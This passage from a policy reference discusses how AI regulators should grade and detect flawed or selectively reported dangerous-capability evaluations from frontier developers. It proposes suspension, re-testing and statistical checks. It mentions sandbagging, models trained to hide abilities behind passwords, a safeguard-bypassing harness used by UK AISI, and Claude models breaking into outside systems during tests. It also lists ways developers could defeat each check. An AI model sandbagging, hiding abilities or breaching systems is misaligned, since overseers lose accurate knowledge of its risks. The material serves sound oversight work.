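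Whether a failing should end a regulator's reliance depends partly on whether a new test can fix it. If testers used a poor harness, someone can rerun the test with a better one, often within days. But if a developer misdescribed what its testers did, a new test would produce a sound score but wouldn't make the developer's next description more believable.

### Matching failings to responses

A regulator has five main responses, from mildest to most severe:

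- **Correction.** The developer corrects the record, and the regulator continues to rely on it.
- **Wider safety margin.** The regulator accepts the finding only if the score is further below the threshold than the fault could explain.
- **Re-testing at the developer's cost.** The regulator or an outsider it trusts repeats the test or runs a better one.
- **Suspension for one risk area.** The regulator stops accepting the developer's "below" findings on hacking, for example, and treats its models as above the threshold until someone else has tested them.
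- **Full withdrawal.** The regulator does this in every risk area.

The grading below is this reference's own and does not come from any law or regulator's policy.

| Failing | Could it reverse the conclusion? | Does it favor the developer? | Was it hidden? | Can a new test cure it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error, promptly disclosed | Sometimes | Either way | No | Usually | Correction, with a re-test if the error could matter |
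| No record of effort | Yes, unless the score is very low | Usually | Partly | Yes | Wider margin, or a re-test if the score is too close |
| Final checkpoint not tested | Yes, if later training added ability | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Re-test |
| Hidden favorable change of method | Yes, if material | Yes | Yes | The score, but not the trust | Suspension for that risk area |
| Private conclusion more worrying than the public one | Yes | Yes | Depends on which version the regulator received | No | Correction if it had the private version, otherwise suspension |
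| Access refused without good reason | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Only if the developer allows one | Suspension, or full withdrawal if it refuses in several areas |
| Falsified records, or repeated concealment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Full withdrawal |

Without a record of effort, the regulator has to guess how wide the margin should be. In UK AISI's illustration, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going by this example, the regulator should allow for a shortfall of about 25 points if a developer doesn't state its token budget. Few scores are that far below their thresholds, so a missing record will usually lead to a re-test.

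An untested final checkpoint is often an innocent result of a tight schedule, as it may have been with OpenAI's o1. The developer only needs to repeat the tests whose results came closest to their thresholds.

A hidden change that favors the developer deserves a harsher response than a disclosed one, even if the developer says it forgot to mention the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence about which changes developers leave out. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and omitted 30% altogether. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

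If developers were only forgetting to report changes, they should leave out strengthenings about as often as weakenings. The difference suggests that forgetfulness is not the only cause, but half of the strengthenings also went unreported, so a regulator could not infer intent from any single omission. The study is limited for this purpose because it covers policies rather than test methods, and because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results.

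Differences between private and public conclusions are harder to grade because a short public summary always leaves something out. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but wrote in its private report that a doubling was plausible. A regulator that had received the private report could have asked for a fuller public statement, while one that had only the public version would have been relying on a more confident conclusion than the company held.

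Refusing access should count against a developer only if the regulator needs the material to check the link between risk and result. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can help make a virus needs the helpful-only version and the harness, but probably not the recipe for the training data. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests when METR investigated the company's research speed, yet METR got more access than it had expected. A regulator should treat one refusal among many differently from a refusal of the request that would settle the question.

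### How other proposals differ

Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter rule. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Regulation could stop development if a developer failed to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. Work on high-risk systems should not continue unless the experts judge it very probable that the assumptions hold.

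Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that they could not see how anyone could justify assuming that testers had brought out everything a model could do by acting on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would have stopped work on high-risk systems even at a developer with perfect records. That may be the right policy if the danger is great enough, but it goes beyond the question of whether to believe a particular company. Their list also covers some problems that the four questions don't, such as whether the proxy tasks measure the real danger. Both approaches require the developer to supply the justification.

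*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) offers a graded scheme for a different problem: AI systems that make judgements about people, such as job applicants. An institution would set out the evidence for each claim it makes with such a system. If the evidence fell short, it might have to narrow the system's use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Reconsidering past decisions is a useful addition to the table, because a regulator that suspends its reliance on a developer's hacking assessments should also reopen earlier decisions that rested on the same methods.

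The FDA's policy is the closest precedent for suspension. Under *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), the agency generally stops its scientific review of an application with doubtful data until it has settled whether the data are reliable. The scope of its investigation depends on the facts. If one person was responsible and could have affected only one application, the agency may check only that application.

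The FDA carries out these checks only after finding a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct, whereas the table allows suspension after a single serious failing. An AI developer releases only a few frontier models a year, so a regulator that waited for a pattern might miss a dangerous one. The FDA also has much more leverage than an AI regulator, because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. AI developers generally don't need approval to release a model, so a suspension would achieve little unless the law let the regulator demand safeguards or run its own tests.

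### Hard cases

A correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds, as Mukundan and colleagues point out. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence, mainly a staff survey, inadequate. A regulator can accept the conclusion on METR's evidence and still decline to rely on the survey.

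The distinction would matter for the next model, because staff might give the same answers about one that really could automate research. The survey's faults made a reassuring answer more likely, but Anthropic disclosed most of them and could fix them, so a suspension would be excessive. The regulator should ask for a better survey and some independent testing before it accepts another finding of this kind. Anthropic might feel penalised for being right, but the burden would be small.

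**An undisclosed change that raised the measured risk.** Suppose a developer adopts a better harness without disclosing it, and its new model scores 28% against a threshold of 30%. With the old harness it would have scored 20%. The change made it harder to score below the threshold, so the "below" finding is safer than it would have been with the old harness, and objecting might seem petty.

Suppose the developer quietly goes back to the old harness for its next model, which also scores 28%. Readers will see no increase, even though the model might have scored 36% with the better harness, well above the threshold. An undisclosed change that counts against the developer today can therefore hide a rise in ability later. A correction is enough if the developer also provides a bridging run. But if the regulator keeps finding unrecorded changes, even if some raise scores and others lower them,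 it should conclude that the developer does not control its own methods.

**Many small changes can add up to a large one.** Suppose a regulator requires notice of any change that lowers scores by 5 percentage points or more. A developer could make five changes that each lower scores by 2 points without giving notice, even though together they would take a model from 33% to 23%.

The regulator can prevent this by measuring the total change since the last method it accepted. EU rules similarly forbid banks to split a material change into smaller steps. Whenever the total might have become material, the developer would test the same model under both the accepted method and the current one. The regulator need not suspect bad faith if the developer disclosed each step, but it should treat hidden steps as a single hidden change of 10 points.

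**Secrecy justified by security.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company handles safety evidence that it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company.

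Keeping material from the public need not end a regulator's reliance if the regulator, or someone it trusts, can inspect the material. Otherwise, the regulator should not count it as evidence. A good reason for secrecy excuses the developer from blame but doesn't make the finding more probable, so the right response is a wider margin or a re-test at a secure site rather than a suspension for misconduct.

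*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for placing evaluators inside developers, suggests that confidentiality agreements could protect sensitive findings, as they do in financial audits. It adds that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the results. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but if developers use it to withdraw from unfavorable reviews, the published ones will be favorable whatever the risk. A regulator should therefore insist on knowing about every evaluation that a developer has ended early.

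METR's terms with Anthropic for its November reports were better in this respect. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. A regulator could use that disclosure to decide which evidence to request.

### Objections to the scheme

*Penalties discourage candour.* A developer that expects to lose the regulator's trust may avoid looking for its own mistakes or keep quiet about them. Someone argued to the FDA that a company which discovered fraud and thought the agency unlikely to find it would have no reason to come forward. The agency agreed that incentives were important but left them to its policy on penalties, and it refused to make a general exception for companies that cooperated. It makes sense to decide penalties separately from whether to rely on the data,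 because false data are still unreliable after a company admits to them.

A regulator has to respond much more mildly to an error that a developer discloses than to one the regulator discovers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the regulator will discover a mistake, and that the resulting suspension would cost $50 million. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will disclose the mistake only if doing so costs less than that, as a correction or a re-test might. The regulator can also raise the chance of discovery through inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

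The scheme can't remove the incentive entirely. The regulator can waive an honest company's penalty, but if the mistake hid a dangerous ability, it must still require safeguards, which may cost the company far more than $5 million.

An episode at Anthropic shows why candour is worth protecting. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests, because a misconfigured environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

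The original error made Anthropic look slightly better, but the company found it, disclosed it and carried out a much larger search. By the criteria in the table, this requires only a correction. Anthropic found the error because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, so outside access can improve a developer's own checking before the outsider reads anything.

Under this scheme, a developer can change its methods if it declares each change and measures the effect. Tests saturate and attackers improve, so a regulator that punished every change would end up with consistent but useless results. Near the start of its August risk report, Anthropic lists the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and different rules on redaction. A regulator can examine such a list item by item. Zhu argues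 that the law should require these lists, because a developer can justify changing its framework without necessarily identifying everything that changed.

Some risks have no established evaluation method. Cotra points out that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure whether more capable AI systems might work against human control. In those areas, the regulator often can't know whether an assessment would have come out differently if the risk had been high. It should treat the question as open for every developer and ask each developer to state in advance what evidence would change its mind.

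A regulator can stop relying on a flawed finding that a model is below a threshold without having a better measurement. It can require the safeguards that would apply if the model were above the threshold. Anthropic itself chose to apply such safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 when it could not rule out the lower level for chemical and biological weapons. This option matters most for an agency with a small staff, which can't replace a developer's testing team and may think a flawed assessment is better than none.

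The regulator can also keep using the developer's results selectively. If a company it no longer trusts reports that its model can break into a hardened network, the regulator should still believe the report, because the company gains little by telling a regulator that its model is more dangerous than it is. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

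Precaution will sometimes do too much harm, because safeguards block legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks. The FDA allows for a similar problem by telling suspended companies, in a standard letter reproduced in its *AIP Procedures*, that it may continue reviewing an application if this is "clearly in the interest of public health". An AI regulator could let a small group of vetted users have a model while the re-test was under way. If the law gives the regulator no power to require safeguards, though, the objection is largely correct, because the developer could release the model even after the agency announced that it no longer believed the assessment.

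### Restoring reliance

A suspension needs conditions for lifting it, or the developer has no reason to improve. The FDA asks a company to cooperate with its investigation, remove the people involved from authority over matters the agency regulates, and conduct an internal review with qualified outside consultants. The company's most senior official then signs a plan to prevent further problems, and the agency inspects the company to see whether the plan works. The consultants send their reports to the agency and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit them first. The FDA still investigates further before accepting their findings.

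An AI regulator could set similar conditions:

- The developer identifies every assessment that the failing may have affected, including those of models already in use.
- Outside testers approved by the regulator repeat the affected tests under the old and new methods, and send the results to the regulator and the developer together.
- A senior executive signs a plan that addresses the cause, such as a log of method changes that staff cannot alter later.
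- Anyone who concealed results has no part in approving later assessments.
- The regulator inspects the records and confirms that staff are following the plan.

A run of good assessments would be weak evidence on its own. A developer that still got one assessment in five wrong would have a 33% chance of getting the next five right. That chance would fall below 5% only for a run of 14, which could take several years if the developer assessed a few frontier models a year. Inspecting the records and repeating selected tests would give the regulator useful evidence much sooner.

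The regulator should restore reliance one risk area at a time, since repairing the hacking tests doesn't improve the biology tests. It should also publish its decisions, as the FDA does in its *Application Integrity Policy List* of companies whose applications it has stopped reviewing or whose approvals it is withdrawing. A similar list for AI would warn other regulators that might be relying on the same assessments. When a developer comes off the list, the regulator can still require a wider margin for the developer's next model until its own re-test agrees with the developer's result.

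## Finding changed or selective methods in records and scores

A regulator can look for hidden changes of method in a developer's documents, internal records and published scores without having to run a model.

### Comparing published documents

The easiest check is to compare successive system cards line by line. The regulator lists the details each card gives for each test, such as the number of tasks, scoring rule, checkpoint and token budget, and marks everything that has changed or disappeared. For chemical and biological tests, it can take its list of details from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three reports from 2025.

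A missing test matters as much as a changed one, because a developer could drop a test that gave an unwelcome result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, points out that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about whether the company ran benchmarks that it left out. Zhu compared successive safety frameworks, but nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the test methods in system cards.

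Dated copies of web pages can reveal revisions that a developer never announced, as they did for the GPT-6 Astra launch page. A regulator with the legal power could also require a register of changes. Each entry would record the change, its date, the reason for it, any bridging run, and whether the developer had already seen the new model's score.

| Document | What the regulator needs | Likely false alarms | How a developer could defeat the check |
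|---|---|---|---|
| Successive system cards | Two or more cards with similar detail | New wording for an unchanged method | Publish too little to compare |
| Dated copies of web pages | Copies frequent enough to catch brief changes | Corrected typing errors | Block archiving, or revise a page between copies |
| Register of changes | A legal duty to record every change | Many trivial entries | Leave out a change, or describe a redesign as a bug fix |

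The regulator can check a register against the test's code. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU, recommends numbering each version of a test so that the number distinguishes a redesign from a small addition or a bug fix. It also recommends recording the exact version of the code with every run. If the code changed between the tests of two models and the register has no entry for the change, the developer needs to explain why.

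### Medical trials and their plans

Before testing begins, a developer can also give the regulator a dated test plan that describes the tasks, scoring rule, effort and threshold. The regulator can then compare the published result with the plan.

Medicine has used such plans for years. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, so that they can't measure twenty and report only the ones that look good. Under CONSORT, a widely used reporting guideline, they may change the outcomes later if they declare and explain the change in the published paper.

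In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers followed this rule. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with the trial's plan or registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that broke the guideline | 58 of 67 (87%) |
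| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial, on average |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the papers in the study reported more than five unplanned ones on average. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes did not matter if the main results stood.

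The study doesn't show how often a switch made a treatment look better than it was. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching favored statistically significant results in about half the trials. Their own coding seems to have been accurate, with two known errors among 756 discrepancies, though they could count only the errors that somebody noticed.

All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, so a public commitment and a registered plan were not enough to prevent switching. The plans made switching easy to prove, but the people who proved it could only write letters. A regulator with the power to order corrections would achieve more with the same comparison, which would take little work even at seventy hours per system card instead of seven.

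The researchers' replies also show how a plan can fail. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues describe a team that finished its plan after the trial had begun but defended it as early enough because no one had yet analysed the data. The same trial had several conflicting sets of planned outcomes in different places. Other plans are too vague for anyone to tell whether the researchers followed them. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* puts these in a separate category, "imprecise outcome registration", instead of counting them as switches. An AI regulator could avoid most of these problems by accepting only one plan per test, dating each plan itself and returning any plan too vague to check results against.

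### Plans for AI evaluations

Government guidance already favors filing evaluation plans in advance. The International Network calls this best practice. *PREP-Eval*, two of whose authors work at the EU's AI Office, sets out a full procedure in which evaluators file a plan and later document and justify each departure from it.

Few evaluators seem to lodge a plan. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a lodged plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some plans may exist that nobody entered, but if the practice were common, at least a few should appear there.

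A developer can keep a plan secret and still prove its date by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Changing any word of the plan would produce a different hash. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a tool to make plans checkable in this way, acknowledges that adoption is close to zero. A regulator would still have to limit each developer to one plan, because a developer could otherwise publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that matched its results.

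A developer can register its evaluation plan before the model exists, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did for a study of how researchers can get the result they want by trying different models and settings. On 25 March 2026, its authors committed to their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and a rule for choosing future models. They later ran the study on the six models that qualified. A developer's plan would prove little, however, if it had already tried the method on an early checkpoint.

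*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that plans matter for AI experiments because the experiments are so cheap to repeat, though some researchers think this makes plans pointless. When a trial costs millions, the expense stops people from running it twenty times and keeping the best result, but AI experiments have no such limit. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to a developer that wants a low score.

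A better objection is that testers can't plan elicitation in detail, since they have to experiment to find out what works. Under the International Network's guidance, testers set aside 20–30% of the tasks, try out prompts and settings on the others, and use the reserved tasks once, for the reported score. A plan can then fix the reserved tasks, the budget and the threshold while leaving the prompts open. This makes the result noisier. If a test has 100 tasks and testers reserve 25, a score of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 4 with all 100. Small tests would need more tasks for this to be practical.

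### Counting the runs

A developer that runs a test several times and reports the lowest score has not invented anything, and every figure it publishes is real. The effect on the result can still be large. If the scores of independent runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five is on average

1.163 × σ

below the model's true score. With a standard error of 4 points, that is about 4.7 points.

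| Runs made | σ = 1.6 points | σ = 4 points | σ = 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

The middle column applies when a developer draws 100 fresh tasks for each run and gets scores of around 20%. Repeating the same tasks usually produces less variation, as in the earlier re-run example, which had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. But on some tests, scores vary a great deal even when the tasks stay the same. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of a 95-task test of how well models use software tools, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the AI grader, which rewrote its marking criteria each time.

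Near a threshold, a few extra runs can decide the outcome. Suppose a model's true score is 27%, the threshold is 25% and the standard deviation across runs is 4 points. One run has a 31% chance of landing below the threshold. The chance that at least one of five runs does is 84%.

To detect selective reporting, a regulator needs the developer's run logs, which record each run's start time, settings and score. If the system card reports one run and the logs contain five, the regulator can average all five and ask why the developer chose the one it published. The developer may have a good reason, because testers make trial runs to find bugs and some runs crash. The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, but a label is convincing only if the tester attached it before seeing the score.

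Developers can defeat this check by deleting logs, so the regulator should compare the logs with the company's computing usage records. Suppose a system card reports one attempt at each of 200 tasks, and the transcripts average 5 million tokens. The test should have used about 1 billion tokens. If the usage records show 5 billion, the excess is enough for four more full runs. It might also come from debugging, a grading model or another team on the same account, so the regulator should ask the company to explain it before alleging misconduct. A developer could still evade this comparison by charging the extra runs to another project, or make the excess smaller by stopping each run early once the score looked too high.

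No published audit of an AI evaluation appears to have compared bills with reported runs, and outsiders rarely have the figures needed to do so. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight well-known papers on agent tests disclosed what it cost to run the models. These papers were not system cards, and one person did all the scoring, though it is easy to check whether a paper reports cost. In practice, only a regulator that can demand internal records could compare bills with runs.

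### Reading and rescoring transcripts

Transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each attempt, can reveal faults that a count of runs would miss. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which reading transcripts showed that a score was wrong. A scoring bug had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of software tasks. In a simulated airline service desk test, faulty and ambiguous tasks had nearly halved the share of tasks that leading models completed on all five attempts. Neither test measures a dangerous ability, but a similar fault in a test that does could mistakenly put a model below the test's threshold.

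Reviewers cannot read every transcript, so the choice of sample matters. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A regulator checking a "below the threshold" finding should begin with these failures. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones may be a sign of sandbagging, though it may only mean that someone misjudged which tasks were hard.

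A regulator who has the raw answers can also recalculate the published scores. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which introduces a word-based test for language models, includes a script that does this for its results on a set of science questions. The script recounted twelve models' correct answers from the raw records, and all twelve totals matched the published figures. A second calculation gave credit only when the model clearly stated a final answer, which lowered three models' scores by 1.5 to 3.5 points. A regulator could measure the effect of a stricter grader in the same way, without running a model.

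Recalculating scores can't detect missing records, because a developer that hands over only its lowest-scoring run will still pass. Developers also need to keep transcripts well beyond a model's release, because faults may be found late. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes how log analysis revealed real test questions among the worked examples in an official agent harness, after the evaluations had finished.

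### Impossible percentages

Some checks need only the published numbers. If a test has 40 tasks, each marked right or wrong, a single run can score 32.5% (13 tasks) or 35% (14 tasks), but nothing in between. A reported score of 33.0% or 34% is therefore impossible, but 33% could be 32.5% rounded to a whole percentage. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) accounts for rounding by treating each reported figure as a range that extends half a unit of its last digit in both directions.

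To check whether a reported score is possible, the regulator needs the number of tasks and the rounding rule. If scores are rounded to whole percentages, the check works only for tests with fewer than 100 tasks, because every percentage is possible with 100 or more. Reporting one decimal place extends the check to tests with nearly 1,000 tasks.

A score that is impossible for the stated number of tasks can point to an undisclosed change. A single run of 40 tasks can't produce a score of 33.3%, but 13 correct answers out of 39 can, which suggests that somebody dropped a task. A score of 33.0% fits the average of five runs of 40. Readers can also use scores to infer the size of a test. The mathematics scores that OpenAI revised on its Astra launch page (78%, 80.5%, 83% and 87.8%) all fit a single run of 41 problems. If that was the test, the 2.5-point revision to GPT-5.6 Sol's score amounted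 to one problem.

Errors are much easier to detect when a report gives several related figures. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives the example of a program that sorts 7,000 items into two groups, with three published measures of its accuracy. Only two combinations of right and wrong answers fit all three measures. If one measure is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811, no combination fits. A regulator could run the same check on the scores reported for filters that developers build to block dangerous requests, since these filters also sort items into two groups.

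Errors of this kind are common enough to be worth looking for. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) checked 2,456 published results and found that 60.2% were consistent, 10.7% were inconsistent, and 29.1% gave too little information to check. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of developers' dangerous-capability scores.

The check can raise false alarms when a score includes partial credit or averages several runs, or when the stated task count is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that only three of the cybersecurity benchmarks it audited had released as many questions as their documentation stated. Another listed 2,126 questions but contained 2,189. A bigger weakness is that the check can catch careless errors but not selective reporting, because the lowest of five real runs is always a possible score.

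### Scores that don't fit the trend

Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a regulator can ask whether a new model's score on a hacking test is lower than its other results would predict. It needs scores for several earlier models on the same test, and an independent measure of general ability such as Epoch AI's index. It fits a line through the earlier models and calculates how far from the line the next one could fall by chance. The 95% margin is

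t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of earlier models, s is the scatter of their scores around the line, x is the new model's general ability, x̄ is the earlier models' average and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks.

If a developer has tested six earlier models, evenly spaced in ability, and their scores scatter by 5 points, the margin for a model one step further along is about 19 points. The developer could therefore hide a fall of 15 points without triggering the check. Even with 22 earlier models, the margin would be about 11 points, and hardly any developer has run one unchanged test on that many frontier models.

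A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as the developer removing virology papers from the training data. The check also compares a developer's scores only with its own earlier scores, so it would not detect a company that had tested every model equally badly, because the trend would be smooth.

No published work appears to use a trend to look for suspicious scores on dangerous-capability tests. The closest work is from NIST, the US standards agency, which fitted statistical models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three public benchmarks. NIST did this to measure uncertainty more precisely, but a regulator could adapt the method to look for suspicious scores.

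### Scores that gather below a threshold

If developers adjust their methods until a model passes, scores should bunch just below thresholds. A regulator could compare the number of results within, say, 5 points below a threshold with the number within 5 points above it. Without manipulation, the regulator might expect roughly equal numbers, in which case the chance of five results all falling below would be 1 in 32.

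It is difficult to find enough scores near a threshold to detect manipulation. Suppose developers push half of the scores that would have landed just above a threshold to just below it, so that 75% of the nearby scores are below. The regulator would need about 23 nearby scores for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With so few frontier models and numerical thresholds, no single developer is likely to have that many. Pooling several companies' results would help, but it would not show which of them was adjusting scores.

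Bunching also has innocent explanations. A developer may set its threshold a little above its current model's score, or retire a test soon after a model passes it. A developer that knew about the check could also avoid detection by aiming for 10 points below the threshold instead of one. Nobody seems to have looked for bunching in AI risk assessments, and with so few published scores, a search would probably find nothing even if the practice were common.

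Run logs would allow a more powerful version of this check. Developers make many runs for each score they publish, and the logs record the order of those runs. If a team kept changing its settings while scores were above the threshold and stopped after the first run that fell below it, the regulator could see this in a single model's logs.

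## Finding weak testing by re-testing and inside access

A regulator can learn from a developer's records what the testers did, but not what a better team would have got the model to do. To learn that, it has to run its own tests on the model or place someone inside the company.

### Four tests a regulator can run

The easiest check to arrange is a re-run on the developer's own computers, because the developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of a valuable and possibly dangerous model. The regulator chooses which test to repeat only after the developer has published its results, so nobody can prepare for it. The regulator compares a hash of the model file with the hash in the original run log to make sure it has the right checkpoint. Its staff then start the run with the recorded tasks, harness and settings, and take away a transcript of every attempt.

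A re-run repeats any mistakes the developer made in elicitation, so the regulator may also want a replication, in which it writes new tasks of the same kind and keeps them secret. Experts check that each task is solvable. The regulator then runs the new tasks on an older model already tested on the developer's tasks, to see whether the two sets are about equally hard. After that, it tests the new model. A much lower score on the new tasks than on the developer's suggests that the answers to the developer's tasks had leaked. A much higher score suggests that the developer's tasks were faulty or its elicitation was weak.

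The regulator may want to run its secret tasks without showing them to the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such an environment lets one party keep its tasks private while the other keeps its model private.

Even new tasks don't fully reflect real-world conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a score predicts performance only on other questions from the same set, while real attackers may find an approach the testers never tried.

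In an elicitation challenge, the regulator tests whether outside teams with limited resources can get higher scores from the model than the developer did. It gives two or more teams the same checkpoint, half of the tasks to practise on, and a fixed budget, such as two weeks and $20,000 of computing. The budget should match what a realistic attacker could spend, so that the developer can't dismiss a higher score as the result of unreasonable effort. The teams can change the prompts, tools and harness. Each team submits one final set-up, which the regulator runs once on the other half of the tasks. The winning score will include some luck, so the regulator should repeat the winner's run on fresh tasks before drawing conclusions.

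If every team fails to find an ability, the model may lack it or the teams may lack skill. The regulator can tell these apart by giving the teams a reference model whose ability it knows. This could be an older model that outsiders have studied for years, or one that researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The teams shouldn't know which model is the reference, because they may try harder than usual on it.

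The regulator can give the same reference model to the developer's testers. Suppose the model's best known score is 60% and the testers get 45%, three-quarters of that. If they report 18% for a new model, the same shortfall would put its true score at about 24%. This estimate is too rough to use as a correction, because a harness can help one model more than another. But if the threshold is 25%, the regulator has good reason to run its own test.

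### Eighteen passes against thirty-four

Suppose the developer reports that its model passed 18 of 100 hacking tasks. The regulator doubles the token budget, restores the model's memory of earlier steps, and gets 34 passes. If the regulator used 100 new tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.34 × 0.66/100) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. The gap of 16 points is about 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the true gap is wide, from about 4 points to 28.

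If both parties used the same 100 tasks, this formula is wrong, because it allows for one set of tasks being harder than the other. The regulator should instead compare the results task by task.

| | Regulator's run passed | Regulator's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run passed | 16 | 2 |
| Developer's run failed | 18 | 64 |

The 80 tasks on which the runs agree reveal nothing about which set-up is better. On the other 20, the regulator's run won 18 times and the developer's twice. If the set-ups were equally good, each would win about half of these, and the gap in standard errors is

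(18 − 2)/√(18 + 2) ≈ 3.6

Calculated exactly, the chance of such a lopsided split is about 1 in 2,500. The paired test is usually more sensitive because the difficulty of the tasks cancels out, but it requires the results for each task, not just the totals. If the two runs had passed entirely different tasks, the totals would still be 18 and 34, but the gap would be only 2.2 standard errors.

The gap is strong evidence that the developer's set-up got less from the model than a modestly better one could. The regulator should first read the transcripts of the 18 extra passes, in case the model found a shortcut. If the regulator tried several set-ups and kept the best, it should also repeat the comparison on new tasks, because selecting scores can mislead a regulator as easily as a developer.

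The gap doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest, because its testers may have had only three days, or someone may have discovered the better memory setting a month later. The regulator needs the developer's records to find out. Whether the gap overturns the developer's conclusion depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it on either result, but if it is 25%, the developer's finding is no longer credible. The model's limit may also be higher than 34%, since a third team might get 45%.

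A re-test that finds no significant gap may have used too few tasks to detect one. If better elicitation would raise a model's true score from 20% to 30%, a comparison using two separate sets of 100 tasks would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. The regulator would need about 290 tasks in each set to detect it 80% of the time.

### What official testers have done

UK AISI has done much more than repeat developers' tests. OpenAI reports that the institute's experts, when evaluating GPT-5.5, used OpenAI's own Codex to build a custom harness for attacking the model's safeguards. The harness carried a successful trick from one turn to the next, and with it the experts got forbidden answers to the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. Although this tested safeguards rather than ability, an official team using only a simple chat prompt would probably have underestimated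 the attack.

Official testers make mistakes too. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for hacking tests. Both models broke into this one without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. But UK AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given the Astra models extra access at the start. UK AISI had also turned off their safeguards, and the network had no active defenders.

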